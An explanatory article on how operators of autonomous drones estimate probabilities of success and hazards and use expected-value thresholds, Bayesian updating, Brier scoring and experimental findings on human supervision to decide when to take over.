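# How operators' probability judgements shape decisions about autonomous drones

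## What does the operator of an autonomous UAV decide, and where does probability come in?

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. It is autonomous when software decides such things as its route, its height or when to turn back for at least part of a mission. An operator on the ground supervises one or more of these vehicles and can step in. The operator's central decision is whether to leave the software in control. The operator can't know beforehand how a flight will end, so the decision depends on estimates of probability, even if the operator never expresses them as numbers.

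In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulation of a drone search for missing people. The software divides the search zone into sub-areas, and each drone scans its own in parallel strips. A neural network examines the camera images and gives each suspected person a confidence score. Such detectors mistake tree limbs and rocks for people and also miss real victims, so the operator decides whether to approve each suspected find. The operator can also send a drone elsewhere, change its height and speed, or fly it by hand when it seems to be stuck.

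Suppose one of these drones slows down at the edge of a wood and makes no progress for half a minute. It may free itself. The operator could take the controls, but might clip a branch and would have to stop watching the other drones.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of steering it continuously. The idea is older than the drones. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed it for semi-autonomous undersea vehicles, whose tasks included search and the recovery of objects. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

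Supervision arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. In some, the vehicle needs approval. In the simulation by Barr and colleagues, for example, the drone stops when the network's confidence in a find passes an upper threshold, and waits until the operator has dealt with the alert. In others, the vehicle acts unless someone stops it, as the same drone does while it flies its strips. Weaker finds are handled in a way that falls between these two arrangements. The drone scans further around the object, and the operator receives an alert that expires after a set time. If the extra scanning does not raise the confidence above the upper threshold, the software drops the find whether or not anyone looked at it, so a busy operator can end up accepting the network's assessment without making any decision.

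That matters more when one person watches several vehicles. According to *GURU* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that military practice required at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's CODE programme instead had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS. Civilian practice has moved the same way. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone maker Skydio, reports that in September 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones at once. Twelve more public safety agencies have since received similar approvals. These approvals are waivers, but AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the legal deadline for a general rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's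 sight.

How many drones one person can manage depends on how much attention each one needs. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators with extensive control tasks worked well with two drones, while even experienced ones struggled with three or more in complex settings. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a building inspection, using a mixed-reality display that let them move between supervision and manual control. A simulation with six pilots cannot establish how many drones one person can safely manage in real flights, but the gap between three and 15 suggests that the task and the display matter a good deal.

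### Three probabilities

An operator watching the drone at the edge of the wood might estimate three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

One probability the operator judges is the chance that the vehicle will succeed if left alone. *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a University of Georgia experiment that used a game in which a UAV moved through a grid of sectors it shared with a hostile UAV. At each decision point, participants stated the probability that the UAV would reach its goal without being spotted.

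Operators also judge how likely they are to succeed by taking over, which researchers call self-confidence. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 240 students who had identified ships on a display with the help of a decision aid, software that recommends an answer but leaves the choice to the person. The students did not control a vehicle. Before seeing the aid's advice, they rated how likely their own answer was to be right.

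A low estimate of the vehicle's chance of success is a reason to take over only if the operator's estimated chance is higher. If a drone has a 60% chance of getting out of a ravine alone, and a person flying it over a delayed video link would have only a 40% chance, it is better to leave the drone in control. The next section covers how far apart the two estimates must be once the downsides of intervening are included.

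The last is the chance that something is there, such as a power line across the route or a missing person under the trees. Its presence doesn't depend on anyone's skill, but the chance of it affects both of the other estimates. In an invented example, a drone completes 98% of its flights where there is no power line and 40% where there is one. If the operator puts the chance of a power line at 10%, the drone's overall chance of completing the flight is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 92%. If the operator then glimpses a pylon and raises the chance of a line to 50%, the overall chance falls to 69%, even though the drone is as capable as before.

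The hard part of judging targets is often deciding what to conclude when the drone detects none. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) reports five autonomous searches over Učka mountain in Croatia in October 2024, with 78 volunteers spread over the ground as targets and two flight operators at the starting point. The flights tested the search system, not the operators' judgement. On the longest mission, the detector found 71% of the people visible in images where each pixel covered 1.5 to 2 centimetres of ground, but only 37% where a pixel covered 3 to 3.5 centimetres. The decline between those figures was uneven, but the detector generally missed more people in coarser images, as it had in an earlier set of flights.

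Suppose, for simplicity, that those shares were the chances of finding a person in one pass, and that the detector never raised a false alarm. An operator who began with a 20% chance that someone was in a sub-area, and then saw no alert, should lower it to about 7% with the sharper images, but only to about 14% with the coarser ones. The search software on Učka makes similar updates as the search proceeds. It multiplies the starting probability at each point on the map by e^(−c), where c is the detection effort already applied there, and directs the drone towards the areas where the most probability remains.

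### Reliability judgement, trust and reliance

The reliability of a vehicle or decision aid is the true share of occasions on which it succeeds or is right. A reliability judgement is the operator's estimate of that share, stated as a probability. Strickland and colleagues used the answers the students gave after every ship to the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

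Trust is broader than a judgement of reliability. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. A reliability judgement is one of several beliefs that help form trust. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) gives the example of a passenger who is sure that an autonomous car can navigate a complex environment but doubts that it would put his life first in an emergency. In that study's experiments, people's decisions to hand over control in new tasks depended on their estimates of the robot's capability and intention as well as on their overall trust.

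Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the vehicle in control or accepting the aid's advice, and its opposite in this setting is intervention. An operator can take over a drone they trust, perhaps because the rules require it, or leave a drone they distrust alone because three others need attention. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

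Researchers differ on whether trust includes action. Some of the definitions that Lee and See collected treat trust as a willingness to act, or even as the act itself. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, describe trust as the extent of a supervisor's willingness to delegate, but distinguish it from the interventions and reliance that may follow. In their experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. The participants could widen or narrow the formation, trading speed against the likelihood of a confirmed find, but could not steer individual robots. Measuring attitude and action separately lets researchers test whether people's opinion of a machine affects how often they rely on it, which they cannot do if they measure trust by counting reliance.

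The terms "misuse" and "disuse", for the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong, go back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. In a single decision, misuse means relying on the automation when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after an automated navigation system failed, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

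Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. If one image in 1,000 shows a person, a detector that finds 90% of people and wrongly flags 1% of empty images will produce about 11 false alerts for every true one. An operator who sees that many false alerts might stop checking them.

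A count of misuse is a limited measure of an operator's judgement. Someone who leaves a 95% reliable drone alone on 100 flights can expect about five failures. Each counts as misuse, even if leaving the drone alone was the better choice every time, given what the operator could know. Researchers have to examine the operator's probability estimates to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

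An operator's probability estimates can be judged separately on calibration and resolution. Estimates are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the flights given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Resolution is how well the estimates separate the flights that succeed from those that fail. Lee and See apply both terms to trust in automation. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

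The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and averages it over all cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (estimate − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An estimate of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the flight succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. An estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, operators can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is p and the operator states s, the average score over many flights is p(1 − p) + (s − p)², which is lowest when s equals p. An operator who correctly believes the chance of success is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 by stating 0.8 and 0.20 by stating 1.

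The table below gives invented estimates by three operators for the same 20 flights. Nine of the ten flights over open ground succeed, and five of the ten over forest succeed, so the overall success rate is 70%.

| Operator | Estimate for each open-ground flight | Estimate for each forest flight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |

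Operator A gives every flight the average success rate, 70%. A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of those flights succeed, but has no resolution, because the forecast is the same for both kinds of terrain. Operator B is calibrated and also distinguishes the two kinds of terrain. Operator C distinguishes them as well as B does but is 20 percentage points too pessimistic about both. This pessimism worsens the Brier score by exactly as much as A's failure to distinguish the terrains, so A and C get the same score for different faults.

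The score also depends on how hard the flights are to predict. Giving a probability of 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and A beats that just by knowing the average success rate. If 90% of flights succeeded, an operator who said 90% every time would score 0.09 without knowing which ones were in danger. A fair test of an operator's insight compares their score with the score they would get by always giving the base rate.

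A's estimates are almost no help in deciding when to take over. Suppose that each operator would succeed on 60% of flights by taking over, in either terrain, and that taking over has no other drawback. A compares 70% with 60%, always leaves the drone alone, and sees 14 of the 20 flights succeed. B takes over above the forest and can expect 15 successes. C does the same, because 30% is also below 60%, and can also expect 15, despite having the same Brier score as A. C's pessimism does harm only when it makes the worse option look better. If the operators were less skilled and would succeed on only 40% of flights by taking over, the best choice would be to leave the drone alone everywhere. A and B would do that and could expect 14 successes, while C would still take over above the forest and could expect 13.

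## When should the operator leave the vehicle in control?

In the forest flights example, taking over had no drawback, so the operators only had to compare two chances of success. Real interventions take attention away from other drones, so leaving the vehicle in control can be worthwhile even if its chance of success is somewhat lower. In decision theory, the operator weighs this trade-off using expected value. The operator multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total.

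### The expected-value threshold

Let p be the chance that the vehicle succeeds if the operator leaves it alone, and q the chance that the operator succeeds by taking over. Let V be how much more a success is worth than a failure, and c the cost of taking over, in the same units. Leaving the vehicle alone is worth pV on average, and taking over is worth qV − c. The operator should leave the vehicle in control when pV is at least qV − c. Dividing by V gives a threshold for the vehicle's chance of success:

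p ≥ q − c/V

Suppose a successful flight is worth 100 points more than a failed one, taking over uses attention worth 10 points, and the operator would succeed 90% of the time. The operator should then leave the drone in control if its chance of success is above a threshold of 0.90 − 10/100, or 0.80. A drone with an 85% chance of success should be left alone, even though the operator would be more likely to succeed.

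The threshold depends on the penalty for taking over and the value of success. If the operator has several other drones to watch and the penalty rises to 30 points, the threshold falls to 0.60. If the drone is carrying blood to a patient and success is worth 1,000 points, a 10-point penalty is small by comparison and the threshold rises to 0.89. Two operators who agree about a drone's chances can therefore be right to make different decisions. A later section covers whether operators behave this way in practice.

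Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, earlier used the same expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or an automated system should detect failures. Their criterion needs each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The threshold above applies this logic at a single moment in a flight, rather than when a designer assigns the job.

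Whether an automated monitor or a person is better at watching for failures can depend on the prior probability of a failure. In a hypothetical case, the monitor misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound flights, while the person misses 15% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound flights. A miss loses 100 points and a false alarm loses 5. If 5% of flights develop a failure, the expected loss per flight is about 0.58 points with the monitor and 0.85 with the person, so the monitor is better. If only 1% do, the expected losses are about 0.52 and 0.25, and the person is better, because almost all of the monitor's expected loss now comes from false alarms.

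### What a misjudged probability costs

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the drone's true chance of success is 0.75. Taking over is worth 80 points and leaving the drone alone is worth 75. An operator who believes the chance is 0.85 leaves the drone alone and loses 5 points on average. An operator who believes it is 0.40 correctly takes over and loses nothing.

As with operator C's pessimism in the forest example, an error matters only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The expected loss is then V times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, regardless of the size of the error.

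| True chance of success | Operator's estimate | Operator's action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.85 | Leaves the drone alone | 5 points |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | Takes over | None |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | Takes over | 15 points |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | Leaves the drone alone | 40 points |

In the first two rows, the estimate of 0.40 has the worse expected Brier score but happens to lead to the better action. But an operator who habitually says 0.40 will also take over from drones with a 95% chance, and will lose 15 points each time.

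Small errors near the threshold are easy to make, but they do little harm. If the true chance is 79% and the operator says 81%, the mistake loses one point. An operator with little time should worry less about errors this small than about whether a drone that seems safe is in serious trouble.

Misjudging one's own skill can do just as much harm. Suppose an operator correctly estimates the drone's chance of success at 0.75 but believes their own is 0.90 when it is actually 0.70. The correct threshold is 0.60, so the drone should stay in control. The operator instead uses a threshold of 0.80 and takes over, which lowers the expected score from 75 points to 60.

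### How an alert should change the estimate

Much of an operator's evidence arrives as alerts. How far an alert should move the estimate depends on how often the detector catches real hazards (its hit rate), how often it raises an alert when there is no hazard (its false-alarm rate), and the base rate of hazards. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(hazard, given an alert) = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

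Suppose that 5% of flights meet a hazard, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. In 1,000 flights, 50 meet a hazard, and the detector raises an alert on 45 of them. It also raises an alert on 95 of the 950 flights without a hazard. Only 45 of the 140 alerts are real, so the chance of a hazard after an alert is about 32%. If there is no alert, the chance falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

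The operator still has to turn that figure into a chance of success. The drone in the earlier power-line example completes 98% of flights when there is no hazard and 40% when there is one. Its overall chance of success is about 95% before the alert and about 79% after it. If the operator would succeed 90% of the time whether or not the hazard is real, the threshold is 80%, so the alert is just enough to justify taking over.

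If hazards occurred on only 2% of flights, the chance of a hazard after the same alert would be 16% and the drone's chance of success would be 89%, so the operator should leave it in control. An operator who mistook the 90% hit rate for a 90% chance of a hazard would put the drone's chance of success at 46% at either base rate, and would take over. This mistake does no harm at the 5% base rate, because taking over is correct anyway, but at 2% it lowers the chance of success by 9 percentage points every time an alert sounds.

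A second alert should raise the estimate further only if it adds independent evidence. If a different sensor with the same error rates also reported the hazard, the probability that the hazard is real would rise from 32% to 81%. Two alerts from successive frames of the same video provide much less evidence, because a branch that looked like a power line in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

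### When to look again

An operator near the threshold can also gather more evidence before deciding. After the first alert in the example, the expected score is about 79 points for leaving the drone alone and 80 for taking over. Suppose the operator can check a second, independent sensor with the same error rates. There is a 36% chance that it also raises an alert, and the operator then takes over and expects 80 points. Otherwise the two readings cancel out, the chance of a hazard returns to 5%, and the operator leaves the drone alone and expects 95. The average is almost 90 points, so the second reading is worth getting if the delay and effort lower the score by less than about 10 points. If the operator would act the same way whatever the second sensor showed, checking it would not help with this decision.

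Luca Bertuccelli, Mary Cummings and colleagues studied a version of this choice in image search. One person looks for targets in pictures from several UAVs and can put a difficult picture back in the queue to look at later. The researchers call returning to a picture a relook.

Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings (2010), in *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions*, simulated such missions without human participants. Their simulated operator handles one picture at a time. Targets appear at random, on average every 20, 30 or 40 seconds. Each UAV flies to the nearest target and circles there until the operator is free. Search times and detection rates come from an earlier experiment with people, in which longer searches were less likely to find the target. For a search of t seconds, the chance of finding it is

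P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.3 + 0.037t))

In the published coefficients, 0.037 has a minus sign, but that would make the chance rise with time, which contradicts the paper's graph. With a plus sign, the chance starts at about 91% and falls to just below 80% after 25 seconds, which the researchers chose as a point for giving up and sending the picture back.

The curve could fall because hard pictures take longer to search and also produce more mistakes, so it does not show that looking at a picture for longer makes people worse at searching it. This matters because pictures in the simulation do not stay hard. A picture that the simulated operator failed on once is as easy as any other when it returns, which may make relooks appear more useful than they are.

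Even on that favourable assumption, relooks reduced the share of all targets found. When targets appeared every 40 seconds, sending back 30% of searches for a relook raised the detection rate from about 80% to 85% and lowered the share found only slightly, from 62% to 60%. Sending back 80% raised the detection rate to about 90% but lowered the share found to 42%. The share found is the detection rate multiplied by the fraction of arriving targets that the operator has time to decide on, and each relook leaves less time for new targets.

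In *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, Bertuccelli and Cummings (2012) then tested the idea with 36 people, most aged 18 to 25. Each participant directed six simulated UAVs to targets and searched the resulting aerial pictures in three 20-minute sessions. In one session, they had to decide on every picture before moving on. In another, they could send pictures back, and a message suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In the third, the software sent the picture back at 25 seconds if the participant hadn't already done so.

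The detection rate was 73% without the option, 80% with the suggestion and 78% with automatic return. Average search time fell from about 22 seconds to 20 and 19, respectively. But participants did not find more targets overall. They found 55% without the option and 51% with automatic return, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who used relooks more often found fewer targets, though this may be because slower searchers used them more.

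The benefit seems to have come from skipping difficult pictures. Participants or the software sent pictures back 697 times, but participants took only 402 repeat looks. The error rate rose from 23% on first looks to 42% on second looks and 63% on third looks. Some of that increase occurred because the pictures that came back had already caused trouble. Bertuccelli and Cummings also suspect that participants felt pressure to give an answer when the same picture reappeared with nothing new in it. They suggest letting operators skip a picture without returning to it, or pass it to a colleague.

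A second look at an unchanged picture is therefore a poor substitute for the independent sensor in the calculation above. Sending the drone lower for a sharper picture, or around to the other side of a tree, should provide more new evidence, but neither option was available in the experiment. Every picture in the experiment also contained a target. In a real search most pictures contain no target, so the operator has to decide when to stop looking.

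### Limits of the rule

The threshold uses a single value, V, for the gap between success and failure, but a drone can fail in very different ways. Suppose the drone with a 75% chance of success would only get stuck in a tree if it failed. Taking over would succeed 90% of the time but carries a 1% chance of a crash on a road, which the operator values at minus 1,000 points. Taking over is now worth 90 − 10 − 10, or 70 points, and leaving the drone alone is worth 75, so the operator should leave it alone even though its chance of success is below the old threshold. In such cases the operator should instead use the full expected-value sum and list each kind of failure separately.

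Deciding when to leave the vehicle in control requires a common scale for things as different as time and workload. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant in which the best arrangement depended on whether the researchers measured time or workload. The expected time was shortest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. Workload was lowest when the automation acted at once and informed the operator afterwards.

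Operators may not have time to do the calculation once something goes wrong. When an engine fails on an airliner's take-off run, Inagaki explains, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, assess the situation, decide and begin braking. They follow a fixed rule that they stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed and otherwise continue. That speed depends on factors such as weight and runway length, so crews can work it out before the aircraft moves. Drone operators could likewise set thresholds before a flight for the failures that leave the least time to respond.

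The basic rule treats leaving the vehicle alone as final, but an operator can often wait and step in later. In the running example, suppose the drone has a 70% chance of freeing itself, and a rescue attempted after it fails would work half the time. Waiting is then worth 70 + 0.30 × (50 − 10), or 82 points, compared with 80 for taking over immediately. If a late rescue would work only 20% of the time, waiting is worth 73 points, so the operator should take over immediately.

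Automation can hide how quickly an operator is losing the chance to step in and recover. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe the 1994 crash near Chicago of an ATR-72, a crewed passenger aircraft. As ice built up on the wings, the autopilot countered a tendency to turn right without the crew knowing. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right. The crew were surprised and could not regain control. In a 1985 case from the same review, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 masked an engine failure. The pilot also took over late, but recovered at 9,500 feet. An operator who plans to step in only if things get worse needs to know how much the automation is already compensating.

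Often the operator doesn't know the probabilities well enough to name a single figure, but a range may be sufficient. If the drone's chance of success is between 85% and 98%, the operator can leave it alone without narrowing the estimate, because the whole range is above 80%. If it is between 70% and 95%, the answer depends on the operator's attitude to uncertainty. Someone who wants the best guaranteed result should take over, since that is worth 80 points and the drone might be worth only 70. Someone who wants to limit the largest possible regret should leave the drone alone, because that can turn out at most 10 points worse than taking over, while taking over can turn out 15 points worse than leaving it alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

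Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, simulated software that chooses which pictures an operator should search in a limited time. They varied the assumed chance that the operator would find a target. In the shortest mission, the best choice of pictures stayed the same. In a longer one, it changed when the assumed chance was too high, but not when it was too low. An operator or designer can run the same check by trying the highest and lowest plausible figures and seeing whether the decision changes.

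Some duties apply regardless of expected value. If a flight permit requires the operator to take over when another aircraft comes within a set distance, the operator must do so even if the drone has a 95% chance of avoiding it unaided. The operator should first rule out forbidden actions, then use expected value to choose among the rest. One such duty is to leave the final say over automation with a human. Inagaki contrasts this principle with a system on combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an impending collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. The argument for this exception is that a pilot in such danger may be unable to ask for help.

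A duty about risk needs a stated limit, such as the highest acceptable chance of a crash over a road, and the operator then has to judge whether the flight is within it. If a breach of duty is instead given an enormous negative value, the operator could hardly ever fly. For example, if endangering a bystander counts as minus one million points, even a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so cancels out the 100 points for a successful flight.

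## How well can people judge whether a UAV will reach its goal?

The threshold rule is useful in practice only if operators can estimate a vehicle's chance of success reasonably well. Researchers at the University of Georgia tested this with the grid game mentioned earlier, in which participants estimated a UAV's chance of getting past a hostile one. On average, participants gave clearly higher estimates for routes that turned out to be safe, but their estimates were well short of certainty for both safe and unsafe routes.

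### The grid game

Roi Ceren, a computer scientist on the project, describes the game in his December 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning*. From the start, participants could see their UAV's full route through a 4 × 4 grid of sectors. At the first decision point, the screen also showed the sector where the hostile UAV began, but the hostile UAV was not visible after that. The experimenters told participants that it moved in a loop, but not how fast or along what path.

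Participants won a trial if their UAV reached the goal and lost if both UAVs moved into the same sector. At each decision point, they estimated the probability of reaching the goal unseen in a questionnaire. They played ten training trials, then ten test trials. Ceren used all 20 trials from 43 participants in his models.

The hostile UAV's path never changed, so someone who knew it could have given every route a probability of either 0% or 100%. Participants had to infer the path from their results, and losses were the most informative. Suppose the hostile UAV restarts its loop in each trial and spots the participant's UAV in a corner sector on the third step. Any later route that enters that corner on the third step will also fail, while a route that enters it on the fifth step may be safe. A win is less informative because it only rules out the sector that the participant's UAV occupied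 at each step.

### Estimates on winning and losing routes

Ceren fitted a regression with a separate starting level for each participant and a straight-line rise or fall in the estimates within a trial. He analysed wins and losses separately.

| | Routes that ended in a win | Routes that ended in a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Average change per decision point | +0.054 | +0.021 |
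| Change in that slope from one trial to the next | −0.0013 | −0.0049 |

The initial gap of 21 percentage points between estimates on winning and losing routes is the most informative result. By then participants had seen only the trial's route and the hostile UAV's starting sector, so they must have been drawing on the layout or on earlier trials. Based on the average slopes, the gap grows to about 31 points by the fourth decision point, with estimates of about 0.70 on winning routes and 0.39 on losing ones.

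These figures show that the estimates had some resolution. Averages grouped by outcome cannot show whether the estimates were also well calibrated, but they roughly indicate how much participants knew. If half the routes were winners, a person who gave exactly the average starting estimates would have a Brier score of about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0 for knowing the hostile UAV's path. Participants' estimates varied around those averages, which would make their scores worse.

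Estimates also changed less within a trial as the session went on. Ceren interprets this as learning, since a person who knew the hostile UAV's path would have no reason to change an estimate halfway. But a bored participant who wrote the same number at every decision point would produce the same pattern. The losing routes offer better evidence of learning. Over 20 trials, the fitted slope on those routes fell by about 0.09, more than four times its average of 0.021. The slope was therefore negative by the end of the session, meaning that participants became more pessimistic as their UAV flew towards a loss. On winning routes, the slope fell by only about 0.025 and stayed positive.

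### When an estimate should rise

Estimates rose even on routes that were about to fail. Some rise is rational, because a UAV that has survived part of its route has less danger left. If the risk of loss is 10% at each step, its chance of reaching the goal is 0.9⁶, or 53%, with six steps left and 90% with one step left. A participant who understood this perfectly would become more optimistic after each step the UAV survived, even on a flight that later ended in a loss.

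To look for bias, researchers have to include the flights that fail. With six steps left, the estimate is 53%. The UAV has a 90% chance of surviving the next step, which would raise the estimate to 59%, and a 10% chance of being lost, which would reduce it to zero. The weighted average of those results is still 53%. If an observer's next estimate is higher on average even after counting the losses, the present one is too low. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, proposes a formal condition for judging a series of forecasts about the same event. When forecasts meet this condition, later ones should separate successes from failures better than earlier ones, a property called increasing discrimination. The widening gap in the Georgia estimates fits that pattern.

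It is hard to combine repeated risks by intuition, and people often overestimate the chance that a series of uncertain steps will all succeed. A 5% risk per step sounds small, but over eight steps, the longest winning route in the game, it leaves only a 66% chance of success. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* (2020) addresses the same difficulty in a simplified flight task with weather radar images. It argues that people facing changing risks can decide better if they see the cumulative probability.

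The dissertation also shows that participants' judgement was weakest on losing routes that lasted five steps. They generally grew more optimistic until just before the loss, then suddenly lowered their estimates. Each participant had only one such trial, so the pattern might reflect something peculiar to that route. If it also holds for real flights, operators may recognise danger too late to respond.

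### Payment for accuracy and reviews of earlier estimates

Adam Goodie, a psychologist on the Georgia team, and his colleagues used the UAV task to test two ways of improving the estimates. One was to pay participants according to their Brier score. The other was to have them stop partway through and discuss in detail with the experimenter their estimates from seven previous trials. They divided participants into four groups, which received the financial incentive, the review, both or neither.

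Payment significantly improved accuracy. The review had no significant effect, and the researchers found no sign that it changed the effect of payment. All four groups, including the one with neither payment nor review, did significantly better than random or uninformed guessing.

*Beliefs* describes a common form of Brier payment, one dollar minus the squared error, which rewards honest estimates just as the score itself does. But the money could also have made participants study the hostile UAV's habits more closely. The experiment cannot separate honesty from effort, because no group earned money for accuracy under a different rule. Either way, payment gave participants no information about the hidden path, so the unpaid groups must have had access to information that they did not fully use or report. A designer who asks operators for a probability as a formality may get poorer estimates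 than the same people could give.

The non-significant result for the review is harder to interpret. The review may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect, but it is also plausible that the discussion added little, because participants had already seen how those seven trials ended. Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, likewise found that telling people the outcome after every trial had no effect on their forecasts. His participants predicted the first-year grades of 40 college students from their gender, test scores and school grades. They could learn less from feedback than the UAV players could, because one student's grades reveal little about the next student's, whereas a loss in the UAV game reveals part of a path that will appear again.

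### How the learning model works

The Georgia team also tried to reproduce participants' estimates by modelling how they learned (Ceren, Doshi and colleagues, 2013, *On Modeling Human Learning in Sequential Games with Delayed Reinforcements*). Their model used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. Earlier research had mostly studied repeated single-move games, in which players could see the other side's move and got the result immediately. In the UAV game the result comes several moves later, so the learner has to work out which part of the route was dangerous. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, study a similar problem in a game where people work with several AI agents and must decide which one was responsible for a delayed outcome.

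The version in Ceren's dissertation that fitted best uses a learning rule called SARSA. For each position and move, the model stores a value between −1, which stands for a certain loss, and 1, which stands for a certain win. It updates the value as the UAV flies:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next move − old value)

The reward is 1 at the goal, −1 if the hostile UAV spots the participant's UAV and 0 everywhere else. The learning rate, α, controls how far one experience shifts the value, and the best fit was 0.58. Ceren fixed the discount, γ, at 0.9, so distant results count for less than near ones.

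Suppose a move's value starts at 0 and the UAV meets its rival on that move. The value falls to −0.58, then to −0.82 after a second loss in the same place. Earlier moves on the route can also become negative in value. If the UAV approaches the dangerous sector again after the first loss, the value of the preceding move falls from 0 to 0.58 × 0.9 × (−0.58), or about −0.30, before anything has gone wrong on that flight.

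SARSA uses the value of the move the UAV actually makes next, whereas Q-learning, a related rule that Ceren also tested, uses the value of the best move available. Q-learning fitted worse than SARSA, which makes sense because participants in the game watched a preset route and could not choose a better move.

Ceren then added two possible biases. One is spill-over, in which a person who sees a loss in one sector also becomes wary of nearby sectors. The model assigns a share of the reward, ε, to those neighbours and the remaining 1 − ε to the sector where the event happened. With ε at 0.2, for example, a loss would count as −0.8 in its own sector and −0.2 in the neighbouring ones. Ceren compared versions that spread the reward to adjacent sectors, to the steps before and after, or to both. Spreading it only to adjacent sectors at the same step gave the lowest error.

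The other is probability weighting, which makes the stated estimate differ from the model's underlying one. The model first rescales each value to a probability between 0 and 1, so that −0.58 becomes 0.21. It then applies a function that the economist Drazen Prelec devised:

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^β)

Here p is the underlying probability and w(p) is the number the person states. When the exponent β is 1, w(p) equals p. A β of 2.045 best fit the Georgia data. Ceren plots a β of 0.56 to illustrate the opposite shape.

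| Underlying probability | Stated, with exponent 2.045 | Stated, with exponent 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Less than 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

With the fitted exponent, stated probabilities are more extreme than the underlying ones, except in a range just below 0.50 where the curve crosses over. This is unusual because the standard curve, as LaFollette et al. describe it in *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, gives low probabilities too much weight and high probabilities too little, as in the right-hand column. The standard curve comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options, and describes how much a probability counts in a choice. Ceren applied the function to the probabilities people state, so the two results do not directly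 contradict each other.

The fitted curve may not describe a human bias. The underlying probability in the model is calculated, not measured, and the discount pulls it towards 0.50. Even when the model has fully learned that a route is safe, the value four steps from the goal is only 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which rescales to a probability of 0.83. The weighting function turns that into 0.97. On a route that the model has learned will end in a loss four steps later, the probability is 0.17 before weighting and 0.04 after. The exponent could therefore be partly correcting for the discount.

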